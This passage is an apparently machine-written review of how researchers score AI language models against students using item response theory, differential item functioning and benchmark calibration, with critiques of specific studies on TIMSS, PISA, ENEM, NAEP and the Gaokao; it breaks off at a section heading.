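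For a comparison between a model and a national average, the difference in scoring methods matters little, since the random part of the plausible values averages out over thousands of students. It matters more for a claim like "better than 98% of students". In the example, a model with a score of 700 would be above 96.7%, 97.7% or 98.5% of the students, depending only on how the analyst scored them. A fair statement of uncertainty also has to include the differences between the five sets of results:

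variance of the average = sampling variance + 1.2 × variance between the five averages

The sampling variance has to account for students being grouped in schools. Fang and colleagues used the published proficiency estimates to draw each region's distribution, but they do not explain how they handled the booklets or the five values. For South Korea, this probably made little difference to the t-test because its share of the variance was so small. It could matter more for the boxes and whiskers in their chart, which show where individual students fall.

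### Brazil's university entrance exam

ENEM, the exam that Taschetto and Fileto used, is closer to ideal for this kind of study because Brazil's education authority publishes the items, the three-parameter values it uses to score candidates and the anonymous answers of every candidate. The exam has 45 multiple-choice items in each of four areas: mathematics, natural sciences, human sciences and languages. Taschetto and Fileto gave the 2022 and 2023 papers to ten models, replacing the pictures with official descriptions to include models without vision. They collected 19,332 answers in 54 runs.

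In the table below, the scores come from treating each area separately, as the authority does.

| Model | Mathematics: correct | Mathematics: θ | Languages: correct | Languages: θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 84.44% | 2.63 | 97.78% | 2.22 |
| o3-mini | 84.09% | 2.32 | 86.67% | 1.33 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 68.18% | 1.71 | 84.44% | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.36% | 0.51 | 91.11% | 1.39 |
| GPT-4o | 29.55% | −0.30 | 93.33% | 1.75 |
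| Llama 4 Scout | 27.27% | 0.92 | 73.33% | 0.79 |

OpenAI's o3 got 84% of the mathematics items right and nearly 98% of the language items, yet its mathematics score is higher. The smaller o3-mini had similar percentages in the two areas, but its scores are a whole unit apart. This happens because candidates find the mathematics paper much harder and average only 34% on it, so getting 84% there puts a test taker further above the other candidates than getting 87% in languages. The scores therefore describe a model's position among Brazilian candidates in each subject. They don't show that o3 is better at mathematics than at Portuguese in any absolute sense, because the only unit the two scales share is the spread of the candidates.

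Taschetto and Fileto also built their own model, with one dimension for each of the four areas, and fitted it to the candidates' answers. Under this model, o3 scores 2.68 in mathematics and o3-mini scores 1.38 in languages. None of the model's scores differs from the authority's separate scores by more than 0.12. They recommend the four-dimensional model because it shows each AI model's strengths and weaknesses, but the authority's scores already show nearly the same profile.

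The separate scores are also easier to interpret than the single overall score that Taschetto and Fileto report for each model. The authority scores each area on its own scale, so a single θ for the whole exam treats four different scales as one. This makes it hard to interpret cases where IRT appears to reverse a ranking. DeepSeek R1, for example, got 75.4% of all the items right and an overall θ of 1.27, while DeepSeek V3 got 72.1% right and a θ of 1.70.

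Some of the numbers need checking. Llama 4 Scout got 12 of 44 mathematics items right, when guessing among five options would yield about nine. The average candidate did better, yet Scout's score is almost one standard deviation above the mean. This is very odd and may be an error, because under the three-parameter model, correct answers to hard items add little to the score of a test taker who misses the easy ones. The percentages also have different denominators. Each year's exam had one cancelled mathematics item, but o3's 84.44% corresponds to 38 of 45 and o3-mini's 84.09% to 37 of 44. Taschetto and Fileto give no standard errors, so readers can't tell whether the gap of 0.31 between these two models in mathematics is more than chance.

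### PISA scores from about a dozen items

Without a full set of official parameters, researchers have to devise their own approaches. *PISA-BENCH* (Haller, Barth and colleagues, 2025) contains 122 English questions with pictures from PISA tests of 2012 and earlier, along with translations into five other languages. GPT-4o answered 71.0% of the English questions correctly, the best result among the 19 models tested.

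Haller and colleagues found official difficulties for only some of the questions. They fitted the one-parameter model for these questions and converted the results to the PISA scale, on which national averages mostly lie between about 450 and 600. They limited θ to the range from −3 to 3, which corresponds to 200 to 800 points. Because of this limit, a model that answered every available question correctly scored exactly 800.

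GPT-4o scored 800 in reading and 576 in mathematics on the English version, while American students averaged 498 and 481 in 2012. In Haller and colleagues' table, 11 of the 19 models scored above the American average in mathematics, although they write in their main text that the models do worse than students in that subject.

The reading scores are very coarse. Across the five translated versions, 19 models received 95 scores with only 13 different values, which suggests that little more than a dozen reading questions had known difficulty levels. The two highest values are 800 and 713, so a single mistake lowers a top score by 87 points, more than the gap between most countries. On the English version, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scored 800 and the larger 27-billion-parameter model scored 656, a difference that may reflect just two questions.

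The questions also no longer match their official difficulty parameters, which describe the original wording that students saw. Haller and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase questions and supply missing answer options, and they split up questions with several parts. They rightly warn that the scores are rough indications and not evidence that models match students on the whole of PISA.

### American and Italian students

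Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, compared models with students for a different reason. Developers of tutoring software would like to try out new questions on a model that behaves like an average ten-year-old, so a model can be too capable for this purpose. They gave 11 models 489 items from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the main American school survey, using only multiple-choice items without pictures (249 in mathematics and 240 in reading).

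The survey publishes the percentage of students who chose each option. From the proportion p who got an item right, Srivatsa and colleagues estimated its difficulty:

b ≈ ln((1 − p) / p)

An item that half the students get right has a difficulty of 0, and one that 20% get right has a difficulty of about 1.39. They assumed that students' proficiencies follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and converted each model's θ to a percentile. These are some of the results when the prompt simply asked for an answer:

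| Model | Maths, grade 4 | Maths, grade 8 | Maths, grade 12 | Reading, grade 4 | Reading, grade 8 | Reading, grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.7 | 43.5 | 63.7 | 94.3 | 84.8 | 83.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.0 | 70.8 | 79.5 | 99.7 | 98.2 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6 | 98.9 | 96.1 | 99.9 | 96.7 | 83.9 |
| o3-mini | 98.9 | 98.5 | 95.1 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 86.7 |

The stronger models scored far above the average student in every grade. Telling models to answer like an average student in the grade had unpredictable effects. The small model Qwen2.5-7B fell from the 98th percentile to the 5th in fourth-grade reading, while o3-mini hardly changed. No combination of model and prompt scored close to the average student in both subjects and all three grades.

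The exact percentiles are uncertain because they assume that student ability has a standard deviation of 1. The one-parameter model already fixes the unit of the scale by setting every discrimination to 1, so the standard deviation is an empirical quantity, and it cannot be determined from the percentage correct on each item. Srivatsa and colleagues describe the value of 1 as a convention that fixes the scale, which would be true in the two-parameter model but is not true here. If the true standard deviation were 1.5, a model with a θ of 2 would be at the 91st percentile instead of the 98th. Strong models would still beat the average student, since that depends only on whether θ is above zero, but a percentile of 99.6 might not hold.

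Researchers can also compare percentage scores directly, without IRT, if students and models answer the same items in the same form. *The Invalsi Benchmarks* (Puccetti, Cassese and Esuli, 2024) did this with Italy's national school tests. Of the ten models tested, only Llama 3.1 beat the students' average in mathematics, while most beat it in Italian. However, the form differed for the 102 of the 400 scored mathematics questions that have a number as the answer. Students had to work out the number, whereas the models chose it from a list to which the researchers had added wrong answers, so a direct comparison on those questions favours the models.

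### Rasch curves and the Gaokao

Chinese researchers have used the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, in a similar way. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark* (2023) awards points for objective questions as the exam does, and averages two teachers' marks for written answers. *GAOKAO-Eval* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2024) also checks whether the models' marks follow a Rasch curve, in which the success rate falls steadily as questions get harder.

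Gaokao examiners write new questions each year in a sealed environment. To prevent leakage, Lei and colleagues tested models released before the 2024 exam. Fifty-four experienced examiners graded the written answers without knowing that AI had written them.

The curve fitted badly, with an R² of about −0.22, which means that it predicted the marks less well than a flat line at the average. The models did about as well on difficult questions as on easy ones, and their marks varied widely among questions of similar difficulty. Lei and colleagues concluded that high scores do not reflect human-like abilities.

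The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems, because Lei and colleagues estimated the questions' difficulty by combining expert ratings with language models' judgements about which of two questions was harder, rather than from students' answers. Such ratings may rank the questions in roughly the right order but space them wrongly for a Rasch curve, whose slope is fixed. The researchers would have needed to fit the same curve to real candidates' marks to find out whether the models or the ratings caused the poor fit. When they replaced the ratings with the amount of text that OpenAI's o1 model generated while working on each question, R² rose to 0.10, which is better than a flat line but still a poor fit.

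They also report that over 32% of the marks were inconsistent and blame the unusual character of the models' answers. They count a mark as inconsistent if it lies more than one standard deviation from the average for that model and subject, but about 32% of the values in any normal distribution lie that far from the average. The rates of up to 41% in politics may reflect real disagreement among the examiners, but this is hard to judge without the same figures for human candidates.

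Brazilian data allow a better comparison because every candidate's answers are public. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (2024) compared several models' answers on ENEM with those of different groups of students and found that the models resembled none of them. It is a separate question whether a θ from a student scale means the same thing for a model, and the answer depends on how each item functions for models and for students.

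### What a near-perfect score leaves to measure

By 2025, the best models were getting nearly every item right. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) tested 20 models on the 2024 ENEM. All of them beat the average candidate in languages, human sciences and natural sciences, and the weakest, GPT-4.1 Nano, scored below that average only in mathematics. The strongest, o3, got every language item right and at least 94% in each of the other areas. The models of 2026 are considerably stronger than o3, so a test like this is now mainly useful for checking that nothing has gone wrong with them.

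A model that answers all 45 items on a test correctly may still get similar items wrong. We can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about 6.4% of them. A school that plans to use the model for thousands of homework questions might want that limit to be much lower. Getting it below 1% would take about 300 items without a mistake, all with correct answer keys.

Tests built for students cannot rank strong models that answer every item correctly. In the study by Taschetto and Fileto, o3 answered every human sciences item correctly and scored 2.69, the highest score possible on that test. The maximum differs between tests, so when two models reach the maximum in different subjects, the difference between their scores reflects only the tests.

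The remaining mistakes can still be informative if they cluster in certain kinds of questions. Haller and colleagues sorted their PISA questions into four kinds and found that GPT-4o did much better than a smaller model on quantitative reasoning and graphs, but not on spatial and geometric problems. An evaluator could write more items of the kind the model still gets wrong. But the evaluator would have to try the new items on students before placing them on the old scale, and items that hardly any student can solve provide little information about students.

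Another option is to keep the items but change what counts as a good answer. *Can Vision Language Models Be Adaptive in Mathematics Education?* gives five models ten TIMSS problems and uses a nine-question rubric to judge whether their explanations suit the learner, for instance by breaking the solution into steps and offering encouragement. A model that can solve every fourth-grade problem may still explain the solutions badly to a fourth-grader. TIMSS's item parameters don't help in scoring these explanations because they describe how hard a problem is to solve rather than to teach.

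Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to keep a human reference point even when a particular test has become too easy. They note that a human baseline loses much of its use once developers replace a benchmark with a harder one. They also consider the samples in PISA and TIMSS too narrow to stand for humanity, since these surveys under-represent the world's variety of schooling. Their alternative is to express the difficulty of an item by the share of the world's population that could solve it:

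level = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of people who can solve the item, and B is the base of the logarithm. If B is 10, an item that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and an item that one in a hundred can solve is at level 2. A harder benchmark would have items at higher levels of the same scale.

Nobody has given these items to a random sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues have a language model estimate p. They give the model the item, the success rate in a known group, such as the students in one PISA survey, and descriptions of that group and of the world population. Where the data allowed, they checked the method by predicting a whole sample's results from a subgroup's, and the best versions made only small errors. Going from a sample of students to all of humanity is a much larger step, which includes adults who left school decades ago or never went, and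 there are no results to check those estimates against.

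## Whether a scale built on students means the same for a model

Researchers who score a model with item parameters from TIMSS or ENEM assume that each item works the same way for the model as it did for the students. Psychometricians call this condition measurement invariance. It requires that, for every item and every level of proficiency:

P(right answer | θ, student) = P(right answer | θ, model)

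In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) call invariance a necessary condition for comparing scores between populations. Invariance allows models to be much better than students overall, but it requires that once we know a test taker's proficiency, knowing whether it is a student or a model doesn't help us predict its answer. If it does help on a particular item, that item has differential item functioning (DIF).

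### One item with two difficulties

Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1 and, for students, a difficulty of 0. It relies on a diagram that models read poorly, so its difficulty for them is 1.5. A student and a model both have an estimated proficiency of 0.5, based on the other items. The student has a 62% chance of getting this one right, compared with 27% for the model.

A few items like this can change a model's score considerably. Imagine a test of 20 items that all have a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0 for students. A model with a proficiency of 1 would normally get about 73% of them right. If five items contain diagrams and have a difficulty of 1.5 for models, it would get 64% right, and its estimated proficiency based on the students' parameters would be 0.59. With ten such items, the estimate would be 0.22. The model's place among students therefore depends on how many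 items with diagrams the test developer included.

To test for DIF, analysts compare students and models that have similar scores on the other items. Here is an invented example with two score groups:

| Score on the other items | Students right | Students wrong | Models right | Models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 60 | 2 | 8 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 5 | 5 |

The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the rows into one odds ratio:

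α = Σ(AD / N) / Σ(BC / N)

A and B are the numbers of students who got the item right and wrong, C and D are the same numbers for models, and N is the row's total. In the example, α is (320/110 + 400/110) / (120/110 + 100/110), or about 3.3, so students' odds of a right answer are about 3.3 times those of models with similar scores. By a common rule, a ratio below 1.5 is negligible and one of 2 or more is large.

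Logistic regression can also detect a gap that changes with proficiency:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

R is the score on the other items, and G is 0 for students and 1 for models. If β₃ is zero, β₂ gives a constant gap between the groups. Otherwise, the gap grows, shrinks or reverses as R rises. Another method estimates the item's difficulty separately in each group and compares the results, as *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) does for students of different genders and races.

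All these methods compare each item with the rest of the test. If every item were one unit easier for models than for students, the methods would detect no DIF, and the models would look one unit more proficient.

### Six chatbots on a chemistry test

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) believe they were the first to apply DIF analysis to chatbots, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. They used a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 high-school students and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by over 4,800 people. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took both tests 20 times.

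The groups' overall results in chemistry were close, with students averaging 71% and chatbots 76%, but they differed greatly on single items:

| Item | What it requires | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Interpreting models of a solution | 91.8% | 47.9% |
| 7 | Interpreting models of a solution | 96.8% | 66.7% |
| 14 | Calculating a mass from a gas volume | 82.7% | 45.8% |
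| 12 | Knowing what particles make up salt | 56.3% | 86.5% |
| 16 | Tracking concentration through several steps | 42.9% | 91.7% |
| 17 | Applying conservation of matter | 48.4% | 97.9% |

Logistic regression flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry items and 10 of the 40 entrance-exam items. The Mantel–Haenszel method flagged all of these and more, for totals of 17 and 29. The two methods' results have opposite signs on all 20 items that both flagged. This is almost certainly a labelling error, though Zeinfeld and colleagues treat it as a disagreement between the methods. The chatbots got item 22 right 24% of the time and the students 66%, but the Mantel–Haenszel results list it as favouring chatbots. The logistic regression results match the raw percentages.

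As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis 50 times with random samples of students in place of the chatbots. They concluded that the Mantel–Haenszel method raises too many false alarms. Their counts do not support this, because the method flagged only about 2.5% of the item tests in chemistry and 3.4% in the entrance exam, less than the 5% expected by chance at its significance threshold. Logistic regression flagged none in the entrance exam and about 3% in chemistry, mostly on three items that discriminated poorly.

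A more serious problem is that the chatbots' 120 answer sheets came from only six systems. If one chatbot misreads a diagram in all 20 runs, the analysis counts 20 test takers who misread it. The check with random students could not detect this problem because each student was a different person. The p-values therefore overstate the evidence about chatbots in general, though the gaps on items 6 and 17 are large enough to be hard to dismiss for these six.

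Two chemistry experts who studied the flagged items thought that the chatbots did well where a clear rule applies and avoided misconceptions that mislead students, but struggled with diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. The explanation about long calculations is doubtful, because item 16 also takes several steps and the chatbots were very good at it. The experts also knew in advance which group each item favoured, and they did not examine unflagged items for comparison.

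An item with DIF is not necessarily bad. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, analysed 42,180 items from American school tests and found that many words associated with DIF came from minor topics that the blueprint deliberately included. DIF can also mean that a test combines several attributes in one score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on HarmBench, a safety benchmark. At a strict threshold, the Mantel–Haenszel method flagged 13 items when the whole benchmark had a single score, but only one item when three kinds of items were scored separately. The chemistry test may likewise combine knowledge of chemistry with skill at reading diagrams, which are more closely correlated in students than in chatbots.

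### Answer patterns the scale cannot explain

Person-fit statistics check whether one test taker's answers make sense on the scale. A student who solves the hardest items usually solves the easy ones too. The statistic G counts the pairs of items in which a test taker got the harder one right and the easier one wrong. Dividing it by its maximum gives a value between 0 and 1:

G* = G / (r(J − r))

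Here J is the number of items and r is the number of right answers. Model A, which solved the three easiest of five items, has no such pairs, so its G* is 0. Model B missed the two easiest and solved the other three, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs, the maximum, and a G* of 1. The two-parameter model gave B the higher proficiency score, even though B's answers fit the scale as badly as any set with three right answers can.

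In *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, Strugatski and Alexandron (2024) used G, G* and two related statistics to try to catch students who cheat with chatbots. They mixed 20 answer sheets from one chatbot with 380 from students, and did this for each of three chatbots on two tests, the same chemistry test and a 20-item section of the entrance exam. The chatbots' answers fitted significantly worse than the students' in all 24 comparisons. The chatbots also differed from one another on several of the statistics, so a parameter that suits one may not suit another.

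When chatbots made up a quarter of the answer sheets, most of the differences were no longer significant. The statistics derive the order of difficulty from the data, so a large group of chatbots shifts that order towards its own. The researchers had also cut the number of students to 60, which makes any difference harder to detect.

Human answers can also fit a scale poorly, for instance because of a learning disability, so a model's poor fit should be compared with how well humans' answers fit. Answers can also be more regular than the scale predicts. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) uses a questionnaire on digital skills. By one common cut-off, 53% of the model-generated answer sheets about mobile devices were too regular, compared with 37% of the human ones.

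Person fit is not very informative for the strongest models. A model that gets everything right has no pairs to count. If a model misses one item out of 40, its G* depends entirely on which item it missed, and could be 1 if that item is the easiest.

### Whether models and students find the same items hard

In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) gave 18 open models 549 American school items in reading, history and economics and 504 Cambridge reading items for learners of English. They compared the probability a model gave to the right option with the share of students who chose it. Large models were far too confident, so the researchers first adjusted the probabilities to match the students' answers as closely as possible, which makes the comparison a best case for the models.

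The correlations were highest on the easiest Cambridge items, from 0.32 to 0.56. They were mostly weaker on the American items. Some in fourth-grade history were significantly negative, meaning the models were more confident on items students found harder. Larger models did not do clearly better. Säuberli and colleagues conclude that untrained models should not replace students when test developers try out new items.

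The low positive correlations are weaker evidence that models differ from students than they seem. If the percentage of students answering each item correctly averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, a single average student's right and wrong answers would correlate with those percentages at only about 0.41. The negative correlations are better evidence of a real difference.

The ENEM comparison has a similar problem, because even a single student would look unlike students in general on its measure. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* measures how far a model's probabilities for the five options are from the spread of the students' answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. If 40% of students get an item right and the rest are spread evenly over the wrong options, any student who chooses the right answer is at a distance of 0.63 from the whole group. GPT-3.5 was the closest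 of the three models to the students in every subject, probably because it was the least certain. It gave its preferred option an average probability of 75%, compared with GPT-4's 90%. GPT-3.5's answers overlapped most with those of strong students. A student's percentage correct alone explained 89% of the variation in overlap, and adding the student's social background explained no more.

Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models play students instead of answering as themselves. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, ten open models answered 631 American mathematics items in the roles of fourth-, eighth- and twelfth-graders at four levels of skill. The researchers then correlated the percentage correct in each simulated class of 300 with the real percentage. They concluded that models weaker at mathematics generally predict the difficulty of items better, perhaps because a model that finds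 every item easy cannot imitate a struggling student. The table shows four of the models:

| Model | Own accuracy | Correlation, grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 72% | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3-8b | 81% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4b | 93% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The pattern may depend more on who developed the model than on how weak it is. The best predictors were all Gemma models from Google, while Llama-3-8b was the worst predictor in this table despite being weaker at mathematics than either Qwen model. Gemma-3-27b was right 83% of the time, and its correlations were above 0.70 in every grade, so it predicted at least as well as most of the weaker Gemma models.

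The simulated students also made different mistakes from real students. The most common wrong answer was the same for both groups on only 31% to 47% of the items. Acquaye and colleagues put chance agreement at 25% for items with four options, but it is closer to 33% because only three of the options are wrong.

Even a good correlation would not make student parameters safe to use, because correlation does not measure the size of the differences. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a case in which models partly preserved the order of difficulty but had a typical error of 1.90 on items whose difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2. It also reports that ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 items from a Brazilian national exam.

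### Contamination, prompts and pictures

A model that has seen some items in training can get a high score without being proficient. Suppose it can solve 70% of a test's items but has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. It would get 76% right, and if all the items had a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, its proficiency score would rise by about 0.3, or 30 points on a TIMSS-like scale. If only some items leaked, they may show up as DIF in the model's favour, but DIF analysis would miss a leak of the whole test. A better check would be to score the model separately on released and secret items from the same survey. The two proficiency scores should be about the same if the model hasn't memorised any answers.

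Fang and colleagues thought contamination was unlikely in their TIMSS study, partly because the PDF was hard to convert and the items did not appear in existing benchmarks. But the PDF is on a US government website, where a web crawler could collect it, and worksheets or teaching sites may contain copies of the items. The researchers then published the items in a format made for language models, so neither reason applies to models trained since.

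The American school items are public too. Acquaye and colleagues point out that when models were asked directly what percentage of students would get an item right, their estimates were almost useless, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.14. This suggests that the models had not memorised the published statistics, but they may still have memorised the answers.

Prompts can change a score even when no item has leaked. The ENEM study limited GPT models to a single token, roughly the letter of the chosen option, so they could not write out any working, whereas students can work a problem out before they answer. GPT-4 got 23% of the mathematics items right, barely above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. In a simulated twelfth-grade class where every student had the same first name, the correlation with real results also varied with the name, ranging from 0.48 for Eun to 0.77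 for Inaaya.

Replacing pictures with text changes the items. The ENEM study used the exam version for candidates with visual impairments, which describes each image in words. A description may make an item easier, for example by stating the values in a graph, or harder, by leaving out a detail that a sighted student would notice. The difficulty estimated from students who saw the picture may therefore be wrong for a model that reads the description. Zeinfeld and colleagues kept the pictures, which preserves the items but makes the score depend on the model's vision. Giving a model both versions would show how much of its difficulty with the items comes from reading the images.

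### The dispute over human-validated tests

Fang and colleagues concede that proficiency may mean something different in a model than in a person, and that it is debatable whether tests validated only on people are valid for models. They still consider these tests better than unvalidated benchmarks, particularly for comparing models with people. In the longer run, they want tests validated on models as well.

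Sühr and colleagues think researchers should stop using human tests to attribute human traits to models. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number although the robot has no pulse. Models do not belong to the population on which the developers calibrated the test, so the item parameters may not apply to them. Even if the parameters applied, the construct might not, because psychologists derived it from human behaviour. Sühr and colleagues also worry that a pass on the bar exam, for example, may persuade lawyers to trust a model that invents cases.

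Much of their argument concerns personality questionnaires, which usually reverse the scoring of some items. If half are reversed, a model that answers 4 on a five-point scale every time averages 3, which is close to the human average, without having a human-like personality. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) also calls for invariance testing. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compares models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in practical tasks, and Sühr and colleagues cite its results as evidence that such tests do not transfer to models.

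The objection is weaker for mathematics, where a solution is correct however the model found it. A company does not need measurement invariance just to learn whether a model can solve problems like those in TIMSS, but it does need it to conclude that a model with a score of 600 is as proficient as a student with that score. People expect such a student to manage many things that were not on the test, and the chemistry results show how badly this expectation can fail when applied to a model. Over 90% of the students could interpret the models of solutions in items 6 and 7, but the chatbots often could not, even though their average on the whole test was slightly higher.

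Fang and colleagues are right that much of the work behind a school test, such as writing clear questions, checking the answer key and balancing the blueprint, remains useful when a model takes it. But the item parameters need new evidence. If most items work alike for students and models, analysts can keep the students' parameters for those items and estimate separate ones for the rest. In the chemistry test, logistic regression flagged almost half the items as working differently for the two groups, which leaves a weak basis for a common scale. Dropping the flagged items would also remove some of the diagrams, and reading diagrams is arguably part of chemistry.

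Validating a test on models raises the same question, because invariance can fail between models too. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU has 1,763 law questions but only 303 chemistry questions. A model that is 10 percentage points better than another in law and 50 points worse in chemistry would therefore score higher on the two subjects combined. They accept such benchmarks as a way to rank models, but doubt that extra training on legal questions makes a model more intelligent.

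## Fitting the scale to AI models, and when the result can be trusted

Most AI benchmarks have no student data, so analysts calibrate the items on the answers of AI models. If these models' average proficiency sets the zero of the scale, the same model will score higher when the others are weaker. Stanford AIMS Lab concludes in its textbook that one- and two-parameter item response models fit AI benchmark data well, but that the choice of AI models affects the scale. A good fit doesn't guarantee accurate item parameters, because there are few AI models, they take very long tests, their proficiencies form clusters, and many are near copies of one another.

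### Few models and thousands of items

Thousands of students answer each TIMSS item, whereas *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) calibrates the items of 11 benchmarks on just 12 models. Adding items to a test improves the estimates of the models' proficiencies (θ). It does little for the estimates of the items' parameters, because the evidence about each item comes only from the responses to that item. Under the one-parameter model, the standard error of an item's difficulty is at least 2/√n for n test takers, even if we know their proficiencies exactly. That is 0.58 for 12 models, 0.29 for 48 and 0.06 for 1,000.

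Discrimination (a) is even harder to estimate. Suppose six models have proficiencies of −1.5, −0.9, −0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5, and the three weaker models fail an item with a difficulty of 0 while the three stronger ones solve it. The probability of these answers is 11% if a = 1, 65% if a = 5 and over 99% if a = 20. The maximum likelihood estimate of a is therefore infinite, even though an ordinary item with a = 1 would produce the same split about one time in nine. With few models and thousands of items, many items will seem highly discriminating by chance, and an analyst who selects the items with the highest estimated discriminations will choose many of these.

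Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, using up to 192 models. They split the models into two random halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each half, and selected the 25 items with the highest discriminations in the first half. In the second half, these items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors that treat extreme item parameters as unlikely raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

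With very few AI models, even a prior may not be enough. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tried to fit the two-parameter model to 15 AI models while penalising unusual discriminations. The discriminations stayed reasonable, but the fit did not converge, and the proficiencies ran from −15.9 to 11.1. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) calibrated its items on nine AI models. More complex IRT models fitted the observed answers better than the one-parameter model but predicted held-out answers worse in three of four categories. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, however, rejected the one-parameter model on all eight of their benchmarks. With only a dozen test takers, the simplest model may still be the best choice, even if the items do differ in discrimination.

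Researchers often check a calibration by leaving out one AI model at a time and re-estimating the item difficulties. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) did this with 12 AI models and the one-parameter model. On every benchmark, the new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones. This shows that no single AI model dominates the results, but it can't show that 12 other models would give similar difficulties, because 11 of the 12 models are the same each time. Even if all the items were equally hard and every answer were a coin toss, the share of models getting each item right after the removal would have a correlation of √(11/12), or about 0.96, with the original share.

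Comparing item difficulties estimated from two groups with no models in common is a better test. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, calibrated all 14,042 MMLU items on two separate random groups of 500 models, and the two sets of difficulties had a correlation of 0.992.

### Simulations and faster estimators

With real data, nobody knows the true item parameters. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, therefore ran simulations. They took item parameters and proficiency distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks, generated artificial response matrices with three common IRT models, and tried to recover the parameters with four estimation methods:

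- Marginal maximum likelihood, the classical method, which usually assumes that proficiencies follow a normal distribution.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many random sets of parameter values that are plausible given the answers and the priors.
- Variational inference, which saves time by approximating the range of plausible values with a simpler distribution.
- A neural method called a pseudo-Siamese network, which processes models and items in parallel branches and combines the results to predict the answers.

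Across 18,000 simulated conditions, Jiang and colleagues examined whether each method could finish, how well it handled larger benchmarks, and how reliable its model rankings, predicted performance and item parameters were. The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or their proficiencies were not normally distributed, and many AI benchmarks have both problems. Results could also be worse on real answers, because the simulated answers came from IRT models, which real answers follow only roughly.

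Clusters of models leave gaps on the scale where item difficulty is hard to estimate. If half the models are near −1.5 and the rest are near 1.5, an item that only the stronger group solves could have a difficulty almost anywhere in between. *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (2026) offers a method that learns the shape of the proficiency distribution instead of assuming a normal one. However, its simulations used 2,000 test takers, far more than most benchmarks have, and no method can estimate an item's curve well in a region with no models.

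Jiang and colleagues found that 30 test takers were too few to recover item parameters well, according to Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*. They also recommend that analysts run a simulation based on their own benchmark:

1. Fit the IRT model to the real response matrix.
2. Treat the estimates as the truth and generate an artificial matrix of the same size.
3. Fit the model again and compare the new estimates with those that generated the data.

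This is more useful than a general minimum sample size because it accounts for the benchmark's own items and models. But it can be too optimistic, because if chance has inflated the estimated discriminations, the artificial answers will be more orderly than the real ones.

Bulut simulated 160 coding leaderboards, most with a few dozen test takers, and estimated task difficulties with an extended one-parameter model. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.96 with the true difficulties. Since the true difficulties had a standard deviation of about 1.5, this correlation is compatible with a typical error of around 0.4, which is small enough to tell easy tasks from hard ones but too large to rank tasks of similar difficulty.

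Qu and colleagues speed up estimation by replacing the likelihood with a simpler quadratic function that matches it at the current estimates. Improving the fit under this function never worsens the fit under the likelihood, and each step becomes a least-squares problem that is quick to solve. They update the proficiencies, discriminations and difficulties in turn.

Qu and colleagues tried the method on six benchmarks with 541 to 12,032 items and answers from 2,211 models. It was 41 to 86 times as fast as the fastest alternative. A standard program for marginal maximum likelihood failed to converge on four of the six. In their simulations, a popular program for variational inference was substantially less accurate than the other methods. The added speed helps with very large response matrices, but it doesn't make up for having too few answers.

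### Models that are near copies

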